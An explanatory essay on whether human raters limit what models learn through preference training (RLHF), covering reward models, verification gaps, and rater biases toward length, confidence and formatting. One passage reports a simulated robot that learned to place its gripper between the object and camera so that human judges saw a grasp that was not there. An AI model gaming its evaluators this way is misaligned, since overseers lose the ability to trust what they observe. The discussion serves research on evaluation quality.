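# Whether human judges limit what AI models can learn from human evaluation

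## The claim that human ratings cap what a model can learn

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare an AI model's answers, and training then makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and AI companies still use it, or close variants, as one stage in building language models. "Preference training" is a general name for RLHF and these variants.

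Other kinds of reinforcement learning often use a plain score as the reward, such as the result of a game. RLHF uses human judgement instead, so the raters' competence might limit what the model can learn. A model that only imitates human writing is unlikely to become better than the writers. This limit may not apply to a model whose work people only grade, since a grader doesn't need to be able to do the work.

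Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint of a chapter for the book *Designing an Intelligence*, argue that human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They use "prejudgement" to mean that an expert judges the model's proposal, or picks the best of several, before anyone has acted on it. If the model finds a strategy that is better than the expert realises, the expert marks it down, training makes it rarer, and the model never builds on it. Silver and Sutton favour grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a language-teaching assistant. People can still supply grounded rewards, for instance by reporting how a cake tasted.

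Silver and Sutton qualify the claim with "usually" but do not say which cases are exceptions. They also do not report an experiment in which ratings held a model back. Their evidence is the success of systems that learned without ratings. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, found new strategies in chess and Go. Both cases show how far a model can get when the reward is exact. Neither system was compared with a version trained on ratings, so the results do not show how far a model can get with ratings.

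In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) imagined training AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AlphaGo learned from winning and losing. Under RLHF, people would instead compare pairs of board positions and mark the one they liked better. Perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons would train a network to predict their preferences, and the program would learn to reach positions that the network scores highly. Karpathy expected little from this, partly because people can misjudge who is winning when they look at a board. The program would also soon find odd positions that the network happens to score highly, a failure known as over-optimisation. This could happen even with excellent raters, because the fault is in the network rather than in their judgments. Go is an unusually favourable case for doing without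 ratings, since the rules determine who has won. Karpathy conceded that it is hard to find an equally objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies to pursue the alternative. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion, is pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

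### How preference training works

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The rest goes as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model draws each one at random from a range of likely continuations.
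2. Raters read the answers and mark the better one. If several raters judge the same pair, the developers combine their verdicts, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, so that the answers raters preferred get higher numbers.
4. The model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards higher scores.

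For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last training step. In that step, the reward model scores the answers instead of human raters.

To turn raters' choices into numbers, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

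Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Only the difference between them matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. The policy then has its own objective:

maximise (expected reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and it becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the kind of text the raters saw.

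Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 73 prefer A. The formula fits these votes when A scores one point more than B, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Let the scores be 2 and 1, and let the starting model write A half the time and B half the time. If the policy doesn't change, it has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty. If it always writes A, the reward is 2 but the KL divergence is 0.69, so with β = 1 the reward minus the penalty is 1.31. The best policy writes A about 73% of the time, for a reward of 1.73, a penalty of 0.11 and a total of 1.62. With β = 0.1 the penalty has little effect, and the best policy almost always writes A.

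This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is the better answer. If A and B were proofs and only B were valid, the same 73 votes would push the policy away from the valid proof, which is the situation Silver and Sutton have in mind. If the raters split evenly, the two scores would be equal and training would favour neither answer.

Supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes before preference training, teaches a model to predict each next piece of text in example answers written by people. A model that learned this perfectly would reproduce the examples, mistakes included, and would get no credit for improving on them. In preference training, nobody has to write the ideal answer. The training signal applies to a whole response and, as Lambert points out, also shows the model what to avoid. The model can therefore learn from an answer that no rater could have written, as long as that answer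 appears among the samples and the raters prefer it. The reason to expect imitation to stall at the level of its examples therefore doesn't apply to ratings, and any ceiling on preference training has to come from what raters fail to recognise.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Researchers who describe human ratings as a cap have different limits in mind, and the evidence that would settle the matter differs with them.

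On one reading, the cap is a production limit: a model cannot do better than the best work its raters could do themselves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this view, saying that reward models trained on human preferences "may then be bottlenecked by human performance level". Two findings would support a production limit: models stalling at the level of their raters' own work, and that level rising when developers hired raters who wrote better but judged no better. A single clear counterexample would refute it as a general rule. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides a candidate from OpenAI, where RLHF was used to train models to criticise computer code. Human evaluators found that these models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The evidence is good but imperfect, since people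 did the checking and the contractors were not necessarily the best reviewers available.

The same researchers describe the cap differently, writing that RLHF is "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". This is a discernment limit, a level of quality above which raters can no longer tell better outputs from worse ones. It is also the more natural reading of Silver and Sutton, who complain about strategies that raters underappreciate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) likewise attributes the possible cap to the "cognitive limitations of human evaluators". Testing for a discernment limit requires an independent measure of quality, such as a proof checker or the eventual outcome. If the limit exists, raters' choices should agree with that measure no more often than chance once outputs are good enough, and the policy's measured quality should level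 off at about the same point. If measured quality kept rising well past that point on ratings from the same people, the limit would not be binding.

Such a limit applies to particular raters at a particular time. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved as they worked, and AI assistance stopped helping them. More generally, the paper holds that raters will have to improve as AI does for their feedback to remain useful.

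There may also be no fixed limit, only slower and slower progress. Raters may become less accurate as outputs improve without ever falling to chance. If 73% of raters prefer the better of two answers, about 20 judgements are enough to distinguish that preference from an even split with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). At 55% it takes about 400, and at 51% about 10,000. More judgements from the same raters should then keep improving the model, with each further gain requiring more of them. If ten times as many judgements produced no improvement, that would count against this explanation. In practice, very slow progress is hard to distinguish from none. If raters were right 50.5% of the time, it would take about 40,000 judgements to show it, and a team that stopped at 10,000 could easily report a plateau.

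Some theoretical results support the claim and others count against it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so four times the data halves the gap. The conditions include training data that cover the relevant features of the outputs well and a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. The best policy here is the one that scores highest on the reward behind the raters' preferences, so the result is reassuring if raters' mistakes are random, but not if their preferences consistently favour the wrong answer.

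Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the rater as a communication channel. What a person really wants passes into a judgement, and the judgement passes into a click or a comment. Only so much information gets through, and the maximum is the channel's capacity, C. Let M be the number of different things the person might want, all equally likely, and let a right guess by the model cost 0 and a wrong one cost 1. The average error then has a lower bound:

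error ≥ 1 − (C + log 2) / log M

With 1,024 possibilities, log M is 10 bits. If the rater's feedback carries 4 bits, the error cannot fall below 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or one half. Adding labels does not lower this bound, because the number of labels does not appear in the formula. Raising the feedback's capacity to 9 bits lowers the bound to zero.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on holding C fixed. If a second rater notices something the first missed about the same case, their combined feedback carries more information and the bound drops. A language model also starts with some information about what people tend to want, so the possibilities are not equally likely. Cao's bound is best understood as a limit on how accurately feedback can convey a target. It does not restrict the model to the raters' own level of skill, so it does not support a production limit.

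The best current models are poor test cases for any of these readings, because ratings are only part of their training. Lambert lists three methods that developers now combine after a model's initial training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, supplies the score. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 at large scale on verifiable rewards and used preference-based reward models only in the final stage. If a model trained this way outperforms mathematicians, the automatic checks may be the reason, so its success does not show that ratings alone could have produced the same result.

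### When a rater can be wrong

The claim that raters' competence limits a model assumes that their ratings can be right or wrong. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether they can be depends on the raters' role, which developers seldom make explicit.

In the arrangement Coyne calls extension, raters try to answer as the developers would. InstructGPT is the main example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this test, a rater with better judgement than the researchers would look like a bad rater. The developers' judgement can therefore limit what the model learns, however good the available raters are.

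Raters may instead supply evidence. When the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, Coyne would choose raters for their expertise and treat agreement among them as a sign that they are right. When it is about what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive, the raters should normally be representative of that community, and their disagreement is part of the finding because the community itself disagrees.

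In the remaining model, raters are like a small legislature: they have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider public. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a position on a politically disputed question or decline to answer. Dropping raters for dissenting would make the group less representative and so undermine the reason for asking them.

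The ceiling argument applies most directly to evidence about facts. A rater who reports that a proof is correct can be mistaken, and if most raters make the same mistake, training will reward bad proofs. The argument applies less directly when the target is the rater's own preference, such as which of two poems she likes more. She may misread a line or press the wrong button, but there is no correct answer beyond her expertise. If she reads both poems carefully and has no preference, neither is better for this purpose, and the model has nothing further to learn from her. She can still misjudge how much she would enjoy something she has not tried.

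Most real ratings combine the two. Coyne notes that helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, yet developers often ask only which answer is more helpful. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left it unclear whose standard they should apply. A rater who cannot check whether an answer is correct can still have a firm opinion about its length and tone, and will often give a confident preference. Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, so that experts judge the facts and other people judge the matters on which their own views count.

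## Why judging can be easier than producing

Ratings can take a model past its raters only if the raters can recognise good work that they could not have produced. The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that the term covers at least three gaps. A computational gap exists when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, a factual gap when a fact is easier to recognise than to recall, and an aesthetic gap when someone can admire Shakespeare's prose but could not write it. These gaps have different causes and do not all help a model equally.

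### Finding a solution and checking one

A common example of the computational gap is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route around a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking that a proposed route through 20 points visits each point once and follows existing links takes about 40 simple steps. Finding a route can be much harder. There are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips through 20 points. Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but the worst-case running time of every known method still increases very rapidly as the network grows.

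A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is also in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson and colleagues overstate the case when they call finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems.

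We would learn little about human raters from a proof that P and NP differ. It would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have no quick general solution method, although typical cases might still be easy. It would not show that a rater can check a legal brief faster than a lawyer can write one, because nobody has shown that legal briefs can be checked quickly. If P equalled NP, checking could still be easier than solving in practice, because a method that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is too slow to use.

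In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that could recognize correct answers but not produce them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small model, on pairs of routes of which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. A route's score was how much more likely the model had become to write it than before training. On new networks, the model scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time, but it could not write a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data. The researchers also proved that such a model may need to raise the probability of a correct answer only by a fixed factor to rank correct answers above incorrect ones by a given margin. The correct answer can therefore remain very unlikely. For example, raising a probability of one in a billion by a factor of 20 makes it only one in 50 million.

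A good judge is therefore not automatically a good producer, but can become one through search. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes, anyone who can verify solutions can also generate them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between judging and producing depends on how much searching is required. If 1% of a model's answers are good, a batch of 100 contains at least one good answer 63% of the time, and a batch of 300 does 95% of the time. If only one answer in 50 million is good, no human rater could realistically review enough answers to find it.

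Preference training makes this search easier. A reward model tests most of the candidate answers, and each round of training makes good answers more common, so the next round starts with better candidates.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also argues, in what it calls an informal sketch, that the gap is wider in creative work. A story has to be new as well as good, so the writer has to look beyond familiar solutions. The argument is plausible for writers, but it omits a difficulty for the judge, who has to know a good deal of existing work to tell whether a story is new.

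### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Psychologists have long distinguished remembering a name from picking it out of a list. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same difference in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that none could have appeared in the models' earlier training data. They trained eight open models, from four families, on sentences stating these facts.

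The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers. For a time, some recognised the facts far more often than chance while recalling almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off. But when the researchers trained the models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both answers as correct.

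Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models either supplied the figure or judged whether a proposed one was correct. Half the proposed figures were correct, so guessing would score 50% on judging and almost nothing on supplying the figure. A fairer benchmark for judging is the score of a model that judges correctly whenever it could have supplied the figure and guesses otherwise. The last column gives this score.

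| Model and test | Supplies the answer | Judges a proposed answer | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, average of three subjects | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, average of three subjects | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| GPT 5.4, basketball scores from around 2013 | 50% | 84% | 75% |

Recall and guessing account for almost all of the apparently large gaps in the averages. The basketball result is better evidence of recognition without recall. Suppose two people disagree about the score of a 2013 game and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the right one about half the time. If they instead ask it to judge each of their answers separately, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, according to Davidson and colleagues' calculations. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

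How easily someone can recognise a fact also depends on the alternatives. It takes less knowledge to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject London. Similarly, a rater comparing two answers may know enough to choose between them when one is badly wrong, but not when both are nearly right.

The gap between recognising and recalling facts helps a model surpass its raters less than the gap between checking and finding solutions to computational problems does. A rater can recognise only facts she has already met in some form, but anyone who knows the rules can check a Hamiltonian cycle that nobody has seen before.

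### The backflip experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people can use comparisons to teach a skill they could not demonstrate. The researchers wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person cannot easily demonstrate a backflip for Hopper, because its body is nothing like a human one and a controller has to set the forces at its joints from moment to moment.

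Instead, a person watched two one- or two-second clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model trained on these choices scored the robot's practice, and as the robot improved, the person compared new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, the robot had practised for about 70 simulated hours by then. The clips totalled at most an hour, so the person saw no more than about 1.4% of the practice.

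The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand. It produced a backflip, but one they considered much less elegant than the one trained from human comparisons. Judging the movement was quicker than specifying it and, at least in the researchers' view, gave a better result. They made the backflip comparisons themselves, so this part of the work does not show what untrained raters can do.

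Contractors supplied most of the feedback in the paper's other experiments, which used tasks with a known score. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than 700 comparisons computed from the true score. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to watch, which would mean the raters were limited by what they could see rather than by how well they understood the game.

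In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the approach the basis of a wider research programme. They proposed learning rewards from people for tasks whose goals users understand only implicitly, because users cannot write a formula for a goal they cannot put into words.

### From movements to text

Meta applied the same reasoning to writing. Its researchers collected more than a million human comparisons to train the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a model that imitates human-written answers is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". It argues that preference training avoids this cap because annotators can tell which of two answers is better even when they could have written neither. The paper compares this to appreciating and criticising art without being an accomplished artist.

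This is the developers' interpretation rather than a controlled result. They "posit" that preference training fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models. Their main evidence is that scores rose over successive versions of the model as the worst answers disappeared. Those scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences, so they are not independent evidence that the model had come to write better than the annotators. The developers also did not test how much the model would have improved through imitation if they had spent the same money on more human-written answers.

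Llama 2's developers used search in training. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best, and the developers trained the model on that answer. The more answers the model wrote, the higher the best one scored, while the median score stayed the same, so the improvement came from selecting among the answers.

The paper also suggests that comparing answers is harder when they are similar in quality. Annotators recorded how much better they thought the preferred answer was. On helpfulness, Meta's reward model matched their choice 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another less when the two answers were similar. As a model's answers become more alike in quality, each comparison is therefore likely to provide less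 information about which is better.

### Why a separate reward model can help

A computer can also learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by adjusting the policy itself to fit the raters' choices. DPO is simpler, but training a reward model and then using it to improve the policy often works better, even though the reward model cannot contain more information about the raters' preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

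The researchers first proved that the two-stage and direct methods should arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences. They then compared the methods on a summarising task, using the same human comparisons and the same starting model. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, this policy's summaries won 10 to 12 percentage points more of their comparisons than the direct method's did. The difference stayed about the same with smaller portions of the human data.

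Their explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, so the reward model has a simpler job to learn than the policy. They illustrate this with a maze. A reward model only has to learn to check whether a route reaches the exit without going through a wall. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every square, which takes far more examples. Once the reward model has learned its simple rule, reinforcement learning can work out the turns by trial and error. Training then only has to search the policies that do well under some simple rule, instead of all possible policies.

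If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They asked for summaries of only two words, which makes writing much simpler, and the two-stage method gained about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person, and the two-stage method gained nothing. Judging is no easier in this second test because a reward model can predict the score reliably only if it has learned the reference, and a policy that has learned the reference can copy it out.

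These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from summarising, and both changes altered more than the difficulty of judging. The researchers say only that they failed to falsify the explanation. They also found that a policy used as its own reward model predicted preferences less accurately than a separate reward model, and took this as a sign that policies are harder to learn. That interpretation is open to dispute. In a Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, the policy-based judge scored 99.3% and the separate one 98.0%, even though the gap in difficulty between judging and producing was about as wide as it could be. Razin and colleagues argue that policy-based judges do worse elsewhere because they depend too much on exact wording, so training them to favour one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase.

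The two-stage method only makes better use of the comparisons that raters have already made. Swamy and colleagues expect its advantage to disappear with unlimited data. Their explanation gives no reason to think that a separate reward model would correct a mistake the raters share.

### Where checking costs as much as producing

Some work is no easier to judge than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how long various tasks take to do and to check. Sudoku puzzles are slow to solve but quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people can take much longer than suggesting it.

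An essay is hard to check because it is correct only if every claim in it is true. Suppose it makes 40 factual claims and each takes 15 minutes to look up. A checker who finds a mistake early can reject the essay within an hour, but approving it takes ten hours, and a careless writer could have produced it in one. A rater with five minutes will check few claims, if any, and judge the rest by how plausible they sound.

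Security flaws raise the same difficulty, because a layperson cannot tell whether a website leaks passwords. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but that is true at most of the parts that users see. A reviewer has to rule out a flaw in every line of code, since one bad line is enough for an attacker. Confirming a flaw is often much easier once somebody has pointed it out, which is one reason to give raters help.

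A strategic plan has to work against whatever opponents do. If they have three possible replies at each of ten stages, there are 59,049 possible sequences of replies. The planner may have considered only a few of them. A rater who wants to be sure the plan works has to consider them all, or find an argument that covers many at once.

It can also be easy to check that something works but very hard to check that nothing better exists. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) discusses programs that search for the best possible solution to a problem, such as the smallest circuit for a given job. Anyone can test a circuit with 88 gates, but testing it does not show that 87 would be too few. When the researchers examined their own system, they found three separate layers of checks on the solutions it had built, but no independent check on its 121 claims that a solution was the best possible. Preference training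 avoids the worst of this problem, because raters only have to decide which of two outputs is better.

Even that can be too hard if the important differences are hidden. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay responding to the views of Christiano, who led the backflip work, argues that ordinary products are full of faults that buyers would pay to avoid but do not notice because they do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. According to the essay, Christiano would regard such products as exceptions. The essay does not measure how common they are, but the same mechanism applies to preference training, where a policy gains nothing from fixing a fault that raters never notice.

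How hard an answer is to check also depends on what comes with it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the result may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer supplies the factors, the check is easy too. Wei points out that preparation also helps, since an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. Somebody still has to produce the key or the tests, just as somebody has to write a rubric before others can apply it, but the effort is worthwhile when many answers need marking.

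Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. On his account, training is easiest when people agree on what counts as a good solution, checks are quick, accurate and easy to run in large numbers, and solutions can be ranked by quality instead of only passed or failed. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he observes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it is easy to check, so this success is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

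*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) adds to Wei's list the requirement that a check keep working when a model is trained to pass it. OpenAI's post on the backflip research describes a case where the check failed. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could perceive depth.

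## Where raters cannot tell better from worse

The white lines in the grasping experiment helped because the judges already knew what a grasp looks like and only needed help judging depth. Many rating errors are harder to fix. Raters who don't know the subject, or who have two minutes for work that needs an hour, may judge by length, tone and layout because these are easy to see. Raters may also understand two answers but want different things from them. These problems can arise with a fixed set of outputs, before any model has learned to exploit them.

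### Measuring agreement

Open-ended work seldom comes with an answer key, so developers often check raters against one another. Raw agreement can mislead, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

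Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance they would agree on about 50 pairs. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Now suppose they look for factual errors instead, and each flags 10 answers out of 100. Chance agreement is now 82%, because both raters pass most answers. If they agree on 86 answers, kappa is only 0.22. Those 86 consist of 83 answers that both raters passed and only three that both flagged.

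A low kappa shows that raters are not applying a common standard consistently, but a high kappa can come from raters sharing a bad standard. For example, if every rater always picks the longer answer, kappa is 1 whatever the answers contain.

### Length and confidence

To find out how well experts judge, researchers need a standard that does not come from the experts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, created one for legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as precision and completeness. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then compared the results. They picked the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and typically took just under two minutes over each choice.

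The better versions also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker versions to reverse which version was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the intended version only about 56% of the time. By the calculation used earlier for slow progress, distinguishing 56% from an even split takes about 300 judgements, compared with about 35 for 66.9%.

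The lawyers may be better judges than this suggests. A thorough legal memo often needs more words, so favouring the longer one is not always a mistake. The researchers also deliberately made the differences subtle, and the instructions may not always have produced better work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" version to the "good" one only 69% of the time.

A confident tone can mislead people who are checking facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found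 fewer. The researchers' marking is imperfect too, since they knew what they were testing.

These crowdworkers were paying attention, because when Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different prompt, they rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked those answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to match it.

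The same study suggests that factual errors have little effect on the single overall score people give. A separate group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. A rater can easily see a refusal, but needs knowledge or research to find a factual error.

### Formatting in public chatbot rankings

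Chatbot arenas are websites where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, showed in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the site's ranking changed when adjusted for answer length and formatting. The adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

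*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives a much more detailed analysis, using about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The study estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and the other measured features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, so it would win 52.6% of otherwise even contests. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, and greater length with 8.3% higher odds. These effects on a single vote are small, but adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the models at least ten places in the ranking.

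The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not depend on arena votes. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the raw ranking scored 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting 0.70 and the fully adjusted ranking 0.64. The first two are too close to separate, but none of the scores suggest that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability. Stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes useful information along with any bias. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the formatting.

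Bold text was much less strongly associated with winning when users had continued the conversation before voting. In those votes, a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 3.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange. Perhaps people who stay longer read more closely, though they may also ask different kinds of questions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper describing the arena, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully.

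### Checking whether raters are trying

Arena users are volunteers, but paid raters can also save themselves work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting meant more work. Bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference. People who disliked AI changed more of its labels, including some that were right.

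In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater as someone who judges some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. To estimate how often a rater is careful, a company usually has an expert judge some of the same pairs, but careful people often disagree about which answer is better. If 70% of careful judges would choose the same answer in every pair, and the expert is a typical careful judge, a rater who is always careful will agree with the expert 58% of the time. A rater who is careful on only 80% of pairs will agree 56.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 4,000 checked pairs. Real preferences are often clearer than this, but on three of the four datasets the researchers examined, an ideal inspector would still need to check between 100 and 500 pairs for each rater.

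They propose showing raters some pairs twice. A careful rater should usually make the same choice both times, even if other people would choose differently. If careful judgements repeat 95% of the time, a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest will repeat 86% of her choices. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to detect the difference between 86% and 95%.

This method detects careless raters but not ignorant ones, because a rater who always picks the longer answer, or always believes the more confidently worded one, will be perfectly consistent.

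### Readers with and without literary training

The choice of raters can decide which of two kinds of output wins. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

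Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage. In others they saw a sample of the author's work and chose the passage closer to its style. The 28 writers judged one another's work but never their own. The researchers also hired 516 college-educated general readers online as judges.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows the results of both rounds. Readers favoured the human passages where the odds ratio is below 1 and the AI passages where it is above 1. The percentages, calculated from the odds ratios, show how often readers chose the AI passage.

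| AI passages and question | Trained readers: odds ratio (chose AI) | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio (chose AI) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 0.41 | 1.82 (57%) | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 0.58 | 1.06 (51%) | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 0.67 | 5.42 (70%) | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 0.54 | 16.65 (80%) | 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because they compare the odds of choosing an AI passage with the odds of choosing a human one. When raters choose between two passages, that ratio is the square of the ordinary odds.

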